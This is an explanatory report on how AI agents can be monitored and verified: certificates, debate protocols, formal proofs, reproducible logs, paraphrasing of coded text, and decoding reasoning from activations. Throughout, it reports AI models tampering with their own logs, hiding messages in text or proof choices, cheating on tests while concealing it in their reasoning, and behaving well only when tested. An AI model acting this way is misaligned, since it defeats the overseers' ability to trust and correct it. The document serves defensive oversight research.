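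Their result has two limits. The test counted only known faults, so it couldn't show whether the reviewer's new findings were correct. And when the team reduced the budget, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. Checking on a small budget may therefore be less effective for AI-written code, which is the work that needs monitoring.

The reply addresses only half of the dilemma. Limited permissions restrict a monitor's own actions, but a monitor that shares the agent's harmful goal can still approve what the agent does. Planted faults may not reveal a shared goal, since a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. The argument that checking is narrower is convincing for mistakes, but much less so for a shared goal.

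OpenAI faces this problem because the same underlying model writes and reviews its code. Trębacz acknowledges that the model might learn to write code that its own reviewer doesn't catch. OpenAI says there is no clean way to measure this, so it compares how often the reviewer finds faults worth fixing in code from Codex and in code from people, and has found it similarly effective on both. This is mildly reassuring about a gradual decline in the reviewer's effectiveness, but a model that hid only rare, serious faults would barely change the average.

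A model can also be too lenient towards its own work without any harmful goal. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for correctness or risk. The models often rated an action more favourably when they had just taken it in the same conversation than when they saw it in a new one. On one set of programming tasks, a model's ratings in a new conversation separated correct from incorrect code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its code in the same reply that produced it. In another test, a model was five times more likely to approve unsafe code under these conditions.

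Telling a model that it had written the code did not have this effect. The problem seems to arise when the model judges the action as a continuation of its own conversation. A company that uses a copy of the agent as its monitor should therefore start the copy in a fresh conversation. The company should also test the monitor on actions the model has just produced, because Khullar and colleagues found much less bias when models judged a fixed set of examples from other sources.

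If the monitor's main problem is missing evidence, the company can also avoid the dilemma by giving tools to a weaker model it already trusts. In AJ-Bench, DeepSeek with tools outscored the much stronger Gemini without them. But the tools won't help if the weaker model can't understand the weather correction, however many times it runs the calculation.

### Do related models miss the same things?

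A monitor from a different company is less likely to share the agent's goals, but it may still make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

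The team also had models grade other models' answers. A grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially related ones, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In the depot example, a monitor that accepts the faulty weather correction will recalculate the figures in its interpreter, get the agent's result and approve it, so the interpreter makes the mistake look better supported instead of exposing it.

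Shared blind spots can remove much of the benefit of a second monitor. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of 100 harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, about one action gets past both. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, five get past both.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found similar mistakes even in a different kind of automatic judge. The judges may not be at fault for all of this agreement. If people disagree about the right verdict, or follow an unwritten convention, several judges can reasonably give the same answer and all be marked wrong.

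Apollo Research's finding that two cheap models can beat one expensive model seems to conflict with this. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) offers an explanation. Weak monitors make very different mistakes, so combining them can help, but monitors good enough to deploy make much more similar ones. In its tests, adding a monitor from a second model family neither made the mistakes more independent nor improved detection. Changing a single model's prompt changed its detection rate more than threefold. A company with one competent monitor should probably improve its prompt before paying for a second monitor.

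A monitor related to the agent may also be better at interpreting its work, which could explain why GPT-4.1 sentinels did better than GPT-5 sentinels in Anwar and colleagues' cipher experiment. But the same similarity could make the monitor worse at detecting problems in that work.

A company could try to get both benefits by having a related model decode the text and an unrelated one judge it. The judge would then depend on the translation, and a related model that shares the agent's goals might mistranslate on purpose. If the code follows a fixed rule, the translator can state the rule and an ordinary program can apply it to the text, so the judge doesn't have to trust the translation. This check doesn't work for a private shorthand whose meaning depends on context.

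## Can a weak monitor check an answer it could not have produced?

Many computations are much easier to check than to carry out. A judge that could never have discovered the rule behind a code can still apply it once a translator states it. Similarly, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 do. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding the factors is so much harder than checking them that much of today's encryption depends on the difference.

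An agent can help a weaker monitor check its answer by supplying a certificate, which is extra evidence that lets the monitor check the answer with little computation. The agent does the search, and the monitor rejects any answer whose certificate is missing or wrong. The monitor doesn't need as much computing time as the agent because it doesn't rerun the search.

Suppose the parcel company asks how many parcels a night it can move from its northern depots to its southern ones, and the agent answers 9,000. The agent gives a route plan that moves 9,000 parcels, which shows that the company can move at least that many. To show that it can't move more, the agent points out that every southbound van must cross one of three bridges, which have room for 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 parcels a night. Finding the best plan on a large road network takes a lot of calculation, but the monitor only has to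 add up the plan and the three capacities, and confirm on the map that there is no other way across.

### Checking a product without multiplying it out

Statistical work involves a lot of matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of single numbers, or a billion if n is 1,000. Suppose an agent multiplies A by B and reports that the product is C. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that needs no certificate beyond C itself:

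1. The monitor picks a random column r of n numbers, each 0 or 1.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r.
4. It accepts C if the two final columns are the same.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² multiplications, so one round takes about three million instead of a billion. A correct product always passes. To see why a wrong one fails at least half the time, suppose C has an error in row 3, column 7. The final columns match in row 3 only if the errors in that row, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of r, add up to zero. Switching the seventh entry of r from 0 to 1 changes that sum by the size of the error, so whatever the other entries are, at least one of the two choices makes the sum nonzero and exposes the mistake.

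Twenty rounds with fresh random columns take about 60 million multiplications, and a wrong product passes all of them with probability at most 1/2^20, or about one in a million. If the monitor draws each entry from 1,000 possible values instead of two, a wrong product passes each round with probability at most 1/1,000, so two rounds give about the same bound.

This limit holds for every wrong product, however capable the agent is. A detection rate measured on test cases might not hold for a stronger agent, which may make mistakes that those cases didn't include. But the agent has to hand over C before it learns r, or it could choose errors that cancel out. The test works best with whole numbers. Computers round decimals, so the monitor has to tolerate small differences, which can let small errors pass.

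### Questions the agent can't prepare for

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a weak verifier questions a strong prover and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. It must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with a small probability.

Suppose the agent claims that two maps of the depot network, with the names removed, show different patterns of roads. The monitor can't tell whether they differ or are the same map with the depots numbered in another order. It tosses a coin to choose one of the maps, renumbers the depots at random, and asks the agent which map it used. If the maps differ, a strong enough agent always knows. If they are the same, the renumbered copy contains no clue, so the agent has to guess and would pass twenty rounds of this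 test only about once in a million attempts. The monitor can therefore become confident of something it couldn't have worked out, as long as its coin tosses stay secret.

Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can use this method to check any answer that a computer could find with a polynomial amount of memory, even if finding it takes exponential time. A real agent can't do exponential work, though. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes later protocols in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier takes little longer than it needs to read the input.

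A monitor that reads a log hours later can't ask the agent anything. The Fiat-Shamir heuristic gets around this by turning the conversation into a written certificate, as in *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014). The agent takes its questions from a hash of what it has already written, so changing the text changes the questions. This works for tests like Freivalds's, where the random numbers can be public, but not for the game with the maps. However, the agent can keep trying until a bluff works. If one bluff in a million succeeds, that takes about a million attempts, which a computer can make quickly. A written certificate therefore needs more rounds than a live conversation. With 128 rounds, the agent would need about 10^38 attempts.

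### One complaint out of a million

All these protocols need an exact definition of a correct answer, which human judgement doesn't provide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat judgement as a black box that a computation can query but not inspect. They point out that Shamir's result is false for computations that use such a box, so they have two provers compete.

The idea comes from a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei for debate between AI models. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker judge decides who is right. Suppose the agent has read a million customer complaints in order and kept a running count of those that were a depot's fault. An opponent says the final count is wrong. The judge asks the agent for its count after 500,000 complaints. If the opponent accepts that number, the alleged mistake must come later; otherwise it must come earlier. Each question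 of this kind halves the range in dispute, so after twenty only a single complaint is left, which a person reads. If the agent made no mistakes, that complaint will be one it judged correctly.

In doubly-efficient debate, the judge and the honest debater both need only realistic amounts of computing power. For a computation that takes T steps and S units of memory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the debaters need on the order of T log T steps and the judge S log T. The number of human judgements stays fixed however large T is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Another version covers judgements that vary from one occasion to the next, and the team checked its main theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

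The result assumes that the models can write out their reasoning in steps that careful people could, in principle, judge in full. It also relies on the opponent to find flaws, because no person takes part after training and the company trusts any answer the opponent doesn't fault. If two related models both accepted the faulty weather correction, the opponent would not challenge it and the company would trust the answer.

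A second model may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for computations that consult a black box.

### An error that neither side can find

The halving works because an honest opponent has done the whole computation and knows where the agent went wrong. On harder questions, the opponent may know only that something is wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests with human judges and debaters in which a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

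*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even if an AI's own reasoning is short, writing out every step so that people can judge it may make the argument far too long for the AI to produce. AI debaters therefore have to split the question into parts and explore only some of them.

Suppose two debaters are arguing before a judge about whether a 600-digit number is prime. Fast tests can show that it isn't without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into a million ranges, and claims that each one contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false and has to identify it. Neither debater knows which it is, so a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. If the judge accepts any argument the opponent can't refute, the dishonest debater almost always wins. If the judge lets the opponent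 win by saying "there is a mistake somewhere", an opponent can defeat any long argument, including a true one.

In prover-estimator debate, a protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the opponent estimates the probability that each part is true instead of finding the false part. The prover then has to name an estimate that is wrong, and the debate continues there. In the example, the opponent gives each range a 999,999 in a million chance of containing no factor. These estimates fit its view that the number isn't prime, because a one in a million chance of a factor in each of a million ranges adds up to one expected factor. The prover can't show that any estimate is badly wrong, because it doesn't know where the factor is either and lacks the computing power to distinguish the estimates from the truth.

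The protocol assumes that the honest debater has computing power comparable to its opponent's, and that an honest prover has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. An argument for a true claim fails this condition if it depends on a million separate steps, because the same tiny doubts would defeat it. The honest prover would then need a more stable argument, such as the short certificates that exist for prime numbers. It is unclear how many of the questions a company cares about have such an argument.

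Experiments with debate have used much looser rules than these protocols, so they don't test the protocols' guarantees. These experiments include the blind debates that helped GPT-4o as a monitor and the debate game of Engels and colleagues.

### Code that arrives with a proof

A program can check a formal proof without an opponent to point out errors, because each step is small enough to test against fixed rules. In 1997 George Necula used this to let people run code from authors they don't trust, an approach called proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must never read another program's memory. The author attaches a proof that the code obeys the policy. Before running the code, the recipient's checker uses the code's instructions to work out what must be proved, then checks that the attached proof proves it. If someone alters the code in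 transit, either the proof fails the check or the altered code still obeys the policy.

The parcel company could apply the same rule to its agent and run a script only if it comes with a proof that it writes to a single folder. Ball and colleagues' filtering theorems don't rule this out, because they concern filters that must pass nearly all innocent traffic, whether or not it comes with a proof. The company's rule would also block harmless scripts that come without a proof.

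Language models suit this arrangement because their unreliability matters less. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

In 2024 Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained models to prove that their own answers were correct. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 1,071 and 462 it is 21. A model can prove this by also supplying the numbers 7 and 3, because 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must divide the left side, and therefore 21, so no common divisor is larger. The verifier only has to check the equation and confirm that 21 divides both numbers. The verifier's soundness, its guarantee of rejecting wrong answers, applies to each answer, whereas a model's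 accuracy is an average over many questions. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the verifier rejects those answers.

A proof in ordinary English gives weaker assurance, since another model usually has to grade it and, unlike a formal checker, may change its verdict when it grades the same proof again. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had two open models grade the same proofs up to seven times, and the share of proofs with unanimous verdicts fell with every repetition. Some decline is unavoidable, because a grader that gives its usual verdict 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, gives it seven times in a row only about 70% of the time.

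### 180 million lines that nobody has to read

Until recently, formal proofs about real software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

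The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The team turned these tests into formal statements that the program will not crash on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a language similar to Lean. Rocq's kernel, the small program at its core, checked them.

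OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is too much to review by hand, but nobody needs to read the proofs as long as the checker works and the statements being proved are the right ones. Trying to prove the code safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote fixes for the bugs.

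The guarantee has definite limits:

| The proofs cover | They leave out |
|---|---|
| 239 test entry points | Other ways of calling the libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Programs with a single thread | Errors from threads that interfere with one another |
| A model of RISC-V chips and Linux | Faults in real hardware |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that break no assertion |

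This is good evidence that an agent can do the work of proof, at least when many programs must satisfy the same simple property. Claude Code also did well on a more varied set of tasks in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, which tested it on CLEVER, a benchmark that asks for small Lean programs and proofs that they meet a specification. It proved 87.5% of its programs correct against specifications that were themselves sound.

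Mathematics shows that checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. A team of agents at Anthropic wrote about six billion tokens over nearly two weeks to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge took about six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. The day after its release, independent mathematicians announced that several checkers had accepted every step, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in the others. Andrew Sutherland, who ran most of the checks, told NPR that nobody understands the proof, but that he trusts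 it more than any other he has seen.

### The right proof of the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof proves its statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and 290 of their results came with Lean code. A blog post by the Xena project, which promotes formal mathematics, found that for about 38 of these results (13%), the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of the post's examples, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The code's headline result was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

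The Riemann proof avoids this problem because Lean's shared library contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis before Claude began. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the library's. A company can avoid the problem by writing the specification before the agent starts, or by having someone other than the agent write it.

Checking a formal proof doesn't verify the explanation that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that they don't correspond. They also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The mismatch doesn't make the formal theorem false, but the check covers only the Lean version, not the English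 one. If the depot agent proves that a script is safe and adds a paragraph about what the script is for, the monitor still has to judge the paragraph.

Specifications can also contain mistakes. The CLEVER study excluded some of the benchmark's reference specifications because they were wrong, even though the benchmark exists to test this kind of work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the system. Their company sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the errors in CLEVER support it.

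Testing can help show whether a formal description is accurate. In the same project with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of how Python behaves. The team tested this description by running 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, about 850, were all of a known kind.

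DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to unread proofs more broadly. They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only when people have read it, criticised it and used it, and that large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. This is a serious objection in mathematics, where people want to learn from proofs. To check whether a program can delete a database, a monitor doesn't need anyone to learn from the proof. It does need someone to have read the specification carefully, and only a limited number of people can do that.

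### Goals without a specification

People can save time by writing one specification that covers many tasks. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a project that translated formal proofs and programs from Rocq to Lean, people defined once what counts as a faithful translation, and software generated the specification for each item. Theorem says this made verification 350 times faster than doing it by hand. People could check the depot agent's compression the same way, with a single rule that unpacking any file must give back the original.

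No such rule exists for most of what the company wants from the report. The agent can prove that its ranking follows from the delivery records and a stated weather correction, but not that the correction is fair to the depots, because nobody has defined fairness precisely enough. A statistician might accept one method and reject another because of how snow affects mountain roads. A proof also doesn't establish that its inputs are accurate or complete. If the agent dropped 200 late deliveries before it began, the ranking can still follow from the remaining records.

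A partial specification is still useful. If the company's monitor can confirm that the records are complete, that the arithmetic is right and that the script touched only one folder, a person only has to judge the weather correction. But labelling the work "formally verified" may make readers less careful about the parts that weren't verified. Keles (2026) is otherwise very optimistic about the technique, but complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by the phrase.

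An agent can hide a message in its choice of proof, even when the proof is complete and the answer is correct. The numbers 7 and 3 prove that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, but so do 58 and 25 and infinitely many other pairs. An agent that chooses among 1,024 valid certificates can convey ten bits to anyone who knows the code. The company can prevent this by requiring the smallest pair, or by deleting each certificate once the monitor has checked it. A long formal proof leaves far more room for hidden messages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge bets most of his own proof is unnecessary.

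## Can the agent's work be kept readable instead?

A certificate lets a monitor accept an answer without following how the agent reached it, but only if someone has defined exactly what a correct answer is. For the rest of the depot report, the monitor has to read the agent's work. The company can make this easier by keeping better records, restricting unreadable files, rewriting suspicious text, or working on the model.

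### A log that a monitor can rerun

If the log included the original report, the monitor could read all three saved copies without undoing any transformation. *Loss of Oversight*, as Taylor summarises it, recommends that developers keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. Such a log has to contain each tool call with its code, inputs, outputs, random seeds and keys, and what the monitor loses depends on which of these is left out.

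| Missing from the log | What the monitor loses |
|---|---|
| Code | It sees what went in and came out, but not how one became the other |
| Inputs | It can read the program but can't repeat the run |
| Outputs | It can repeat the run but can't confirm that the result is the one the agent got |
| Random seeds | It gets a slightly different result each time and can't tell chance from tampering |
| Keys | It can't open encrypted files unless the log also has the plain text |
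| Abandoned attempts | It can't see what the agent tried and dropped |

A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its random choices, so the same seed gives the same choices. Suppose the agent estimated the effect of snow from a random sample of 2,000 deliveries, about 10% of them late. A second sample would typically differ by about a percentage point, so a monitor without the seed would have to accept any discrepancy of that size. With the seed and the same software, the monitor gets the same 2,000 deliveries, and even a small difference needs an explanation.

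The log also needs to include abandoned attempts. If the agent drew 20 samples and kept the one with the most late deliveries, it would overstate the share of deliveries that were late by about 1.25 percentage points on average. A log of only the final run would replay perfectly but wouldn't show that the agent had discarded the other 19 samples.

If the agent encrypts a file with the company's public key and logs the plain text and random values it used, the monitor can check the file without holding the secret key. The monitor encrypts the logged text again with the public key and the same random values, then checks that the result matches the saved file. It still sees the customers' addresses, but a thief who broke into the monitor wouldn't get a key that opens every other file.

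The program that runs the tools should write the log rather than the agent, since some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity. That program can also put a hash of each entry into the next one. Anyone who changes an entry then has to change all the entries after it to hide the change, and comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash on another machine would reveal even those changes.

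Rerunning the agent itself is harder than rerunning its tools. The same model with the same prompt and seed may still write different words, because a processor's other work can change the order in which it adds numbers, and the order slightly affects rounding. The company should therefore save the agent's text instead of planning to regenerate it. *Loss of Oversight* also warns that future systems may store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text, or keep updating their weights between sessions. To replay such an agent, the company would have to keep copies of its memory and weights from each session, and the memory still wouldn't be readable.

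Taylor lists logging and reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight research, so the case for them rests mostly on how computers work, with few experiments to support it. That case is strong for anything that passes through a tool, but a log can't contain reasoning the agent never wrote down.

### What an email gateway does with a locked file

A company could keep any agent file that its monitor can't open from leaving the system. Many companies already do something similar with email. The gateway that scans their incoming and outgoing mail can't check a password-protected archive for viruses or stolen data, so they set it to hold such attachments until someone supplies the password or approves them.

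The rule needs a way to recognise unreadable content. One method is to measure a file's entropy, which is higher when the file uses the possible byte values more evenly. Well-encrypted data comes close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, but so do gzip files, photographs and videos, so this test alone would hold a lot of innocent material. It can also miss short strings such as a SHA-256 hash, which in its usual hexadecimal form has about 4 bits per character, roughly the same as the letters of English prose. Checking where a file came from usually works better than measuring how random it looks.

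One method from network security is to inspect data while it is unencrypted. Some companies scan files on an employee's computer before they are encrypted. Others use a proxy that decrypts web traffic at the edge of the company's network, scans it, and encrypts it again. The parcel company could give its agent an encryption service and forbid any other encryption. The agent would send the unencrypted report to the service, which would show it to the monitor before encrypting it and attaching a signed receipt. The gateway would release files with a receipt and hold any unreadable file without one.

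Suppose the company's agents produce 10,000 files a day, and 200 of them are encrypted for good reasons. If a person needs five minutes to review each one, holding them all for review would take nearly 17 hours of work a day. If 190 came through the encryption service, reviewing the other ten would take 50 minutes. Some legitimate work would still be disrupted, for instance when a customer sends the agent an archive and nobody at the company has the password.

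The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. The company encrypted the addresses so that fewer people and programs could read them, and inspection adds a reader. Companies that inspect web traffic often exempt banking and medical sites for this reason, but each exemption leaves a channel that the monitor can't read. An inspecting proxy also becomes a valuable target for attackers, because it handles everyone's data in readable form. The parcel company could limit the damage by using a simple program instead of a language model to check the address list. The program could test whether every row is an address from the customer database and return only "yes" or "no".

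These rules keep unreadable files from taking effect until someone who can read them has looked at them. They don't improve the monitor's own ability to read, and they don't stop a message hidden in ordinary prose, because such prose passes every check for readability.

### Translating a code or destroying it

Some email gateways rebuild attached documents from the parts they recognise, leaving out hidden fields and small programs without checking whether these are harmful. Paraphrasing applies a similar idea to prose. One model rewrites another's reasoning before anyone uses it, which should destroy any code that depends on particular words. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trace paraphrasing to a 2023 proposal by Roger and Greenblatt.

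The steganographic gap is the difference between how useful a text is to a reader who knows the code and how useful it is to one who doesn't. The parcel company's scheduling agent, for example, gained 45 points of accuracy from summaries that gave the sentinel only 10. A rewrite can close this gap by lowering the agent's gain or by raising the sentinel's.

| Version of the summaries | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Gap |
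|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 points | 10 points | 35 points |
| After a rewrite that destroys the code | 10 points | 10 points | 0 |
| After a rewrite that reveals it | 45 points | 45 points | 0 |

Destroying the code stops the two agents from coordinating, but the company never learns what they were coordinating about. Revealing the code lets the monitor see the favoured customer's name, but the scheduling agent sees it too. A company that wants to stop the coordination and also learn what it was about can send the scheduling agent a version with the code destroyed and keep the original for an investigator.

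Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues trained a paraphraser on coin-flip puzzles, and it nearly closed the gap by revealing the code. Scrambling the text would also have closed the gap, but the penalty for changing the receiver's answer prevented that. A paraphraser trained without a reward for a small gap didn't close it, so asking a rewriter to keep the meaning is evidently not enough to make it translate a code.

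This success is narrow because the task had two possible answers and four code words, and the team trained the paraphraser to help one particular sentinel. A paraphraser might also earn this reward by working out the answer itself and stating it, which would help the sentinel answer without explaining the code. That would hardly matter on a coin-flip puzzle, but in an investigation the company needs to know what the agent wrote, and the paraphraser's guess could be wrong.

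Paraphrasing also works only on text that can be reworded without breaking it. If a rewriter changes one character of a gzip file, the file may no longer open. For files like these, the company needs the log or the gateway.

### Reading a cipher from the activations

A model that writes a coded text must connect the code to its meaning, and its activations may retain some trace of that connection. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested whether they could recover the meaning from the activations without knowing the code.

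Fang and Marks first needed a model that reasons in cipher. None of the open models they tried would do so coherently when asked, so they took the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, converted it to Rot13, and fine-tuned the model on 85,500 of the converted examples. The model then reasoned in Rot13 and answered in English. They tested it on 50 questions about the capitals of US states. One question described the state only as the birthplace of the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. In its enciphered reasoning, the model identified the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time.

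Fang and Marks read the activations with the logit lens. A language model turns the activations of its last layer into a probability for each possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would write if that layer were its last. In the intermediate-to-late layers, the most likely token was often the English word that the model was about to spell in Rot13. The match was best around layer 58.

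The decoding then took four steps:

1. Record the activations while the model reasons in cipher.
2. Take the likeliest token at layer 58 for each position, and drop repeats.
3. Have a small language model turn this list of words into readable English.
4. Have a larger model compare the result with the true reasoning, which Fang and Marks could get by reversing the cipher.

The fourth step only measures success, so a monitor wouldn't need it. Fang and Marks improved the reconstruction considerably by keeping only the tokens that the logit lens scored highly. Averaging several neighbouring layers hardly helped.

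Any monitor with an interpreter could have undone Rot13 directly, so the experiment is useful only as a test of the method, and it was probably too easy a test. Fang and Marks point out that they changed the model only lightly and trained it on translations of its own English, which may have left its English representations largely in place. A code that emerged from reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not correspond to English words at all. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about how much models will come to use concepts that people don't have. If models do use such concepts, the logit lens may not find an English word for them.

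### A warning before the tool call

Activations can also be useful before the agent acts. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) read the activations of two open models just before each decision about whether to use a tool. They object that logs arrive only after a model has acted. That is true of a tool call's results, but not of the call itself when a monitor like the one in Claude Code reads it before it runs.

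The first step used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero at any moment. Some of these features are specific enough for people to label. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the features, then predicted whether the task called for a tool. A second probe predicted whether the next call would be low, medium or high risk. Looking something up mostly counted as low risk, while logging in or sending a message outside the system counted as high.

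The first probe gave a stronger and more stable signal than the second, which was more sensitive to the data. A plain probe on the raw activations predicted better than one on the features, but Tatsat and Shater preferred the features because an auditor can see which ones triggered a warning. They also set some features to zero to check which ones the probe relied on. As they acknowledge, this doesn't test whether those features caused the agent to act.

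The "risk" labels came from keywords and describe the kind of action, so an honest email and a malicious one can get the same rating. If the depot agent were about to send its encrypted file to a stranger, such a probe might warn that a risky call was coming, but it wouldn't reveal the file's contents, because the encryption program ran outside the model.

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight*, which AISI published in May 2026. They judged white-box methods promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Simple probes have begun to appear in products, while more advanced techniques remain experimental. Taylor adds, as a personal observation, that researchers can usually find a hidden goal they have built into a model if the model is aware of it, for example with white-box methods.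 This is much harder when the model has no such awareness, as with some hidden triggers.

The method also depends on who runs the monitor. A developer can read its own model's activations, but a parcel company that rents the model usually can't.

### Training a model to write more informative reasoning

The company would need less decoding if the model wrote down what mattered. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (*Monitorability Is Trainable*, 2026) tried to train models directly to do this. They wanted the chain of thought to reveal as much as possible about the output, so that a monitor could use it to look for problems nobody had listed in advance.

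For each prompt x, the model makes n attempts, each with a chain of thought z and an output o. Attempt i then earns this reward:

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k P(o_i | x, z_k))]

P is the model's probability for the output, and |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. The reward compares how likely the output is after the reasoning that produced it with how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from all n attempts.

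Suppose the agent makes four attempts to name the worst depot, and the first names Northgate, treated here as one token. The probability of that answer is 0.8 given the first attempt's reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 given the reasoning in the others. The average over all four is 0.3, so the first attempt's reward is log2(0.8/0.3), or about 1.4 bits. If the reasoning were boilerplate that fitted any depot, the answer would have a probability of 0.3 after every attempt's reasoning and the reward would be zero.

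Anwar, Bakker and colleagues used the same quantity in their earlier study, alongside a task reward and a reward from a monitor. The new method drops those two rewards, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It also caps the remaining reward at the 75th percentile of each group of attempts, which focuses the training on the least informative reasoning.

A model could cheat on this reward by inventing a code, such as opening with one phrase when it is going to blame a northern depot and another for a southern one. The team therefore penalises the model if its outputs after a given chain of thought drift too far from those of the starting model. The starting model attaches no such meaning to the opening phrase, so using a new code would bring a large penalty. But the reward measures how much the text helps the model itself, not a separate reader. If the starting model already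 had a private code, text in that code would earn the reward, and the penalty would do nothing to remove it.

### What the training recovered

The team tested the method on models whose reasoning it had deliberately made harder to monitor. One was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on visible programming tests while keeping the evidence out of its chain of thought. In the table, "cheated" means a program passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

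| Model | Cheated | Solved the task properly | Cheating the monitor caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85 programs in 100 to about 17. If the model had kept cheating as often as before, about 54 would still have escaped the monitor, so more of the improvement came from changed behaviour than from better detection. The team likewise found that the model mainly shifted to reasoning that the starting model would already have turned into correct code. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement and distinguish it from revelation, in which the model does the same thing as before but writes it down.

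Either would be an improvement for the parcel company, but replacement complicates measuring monitorability, because a method can look good by removing the easy cases of bad behaviour while leaving the hard ones. Here the remaining cases were also easier to catch.

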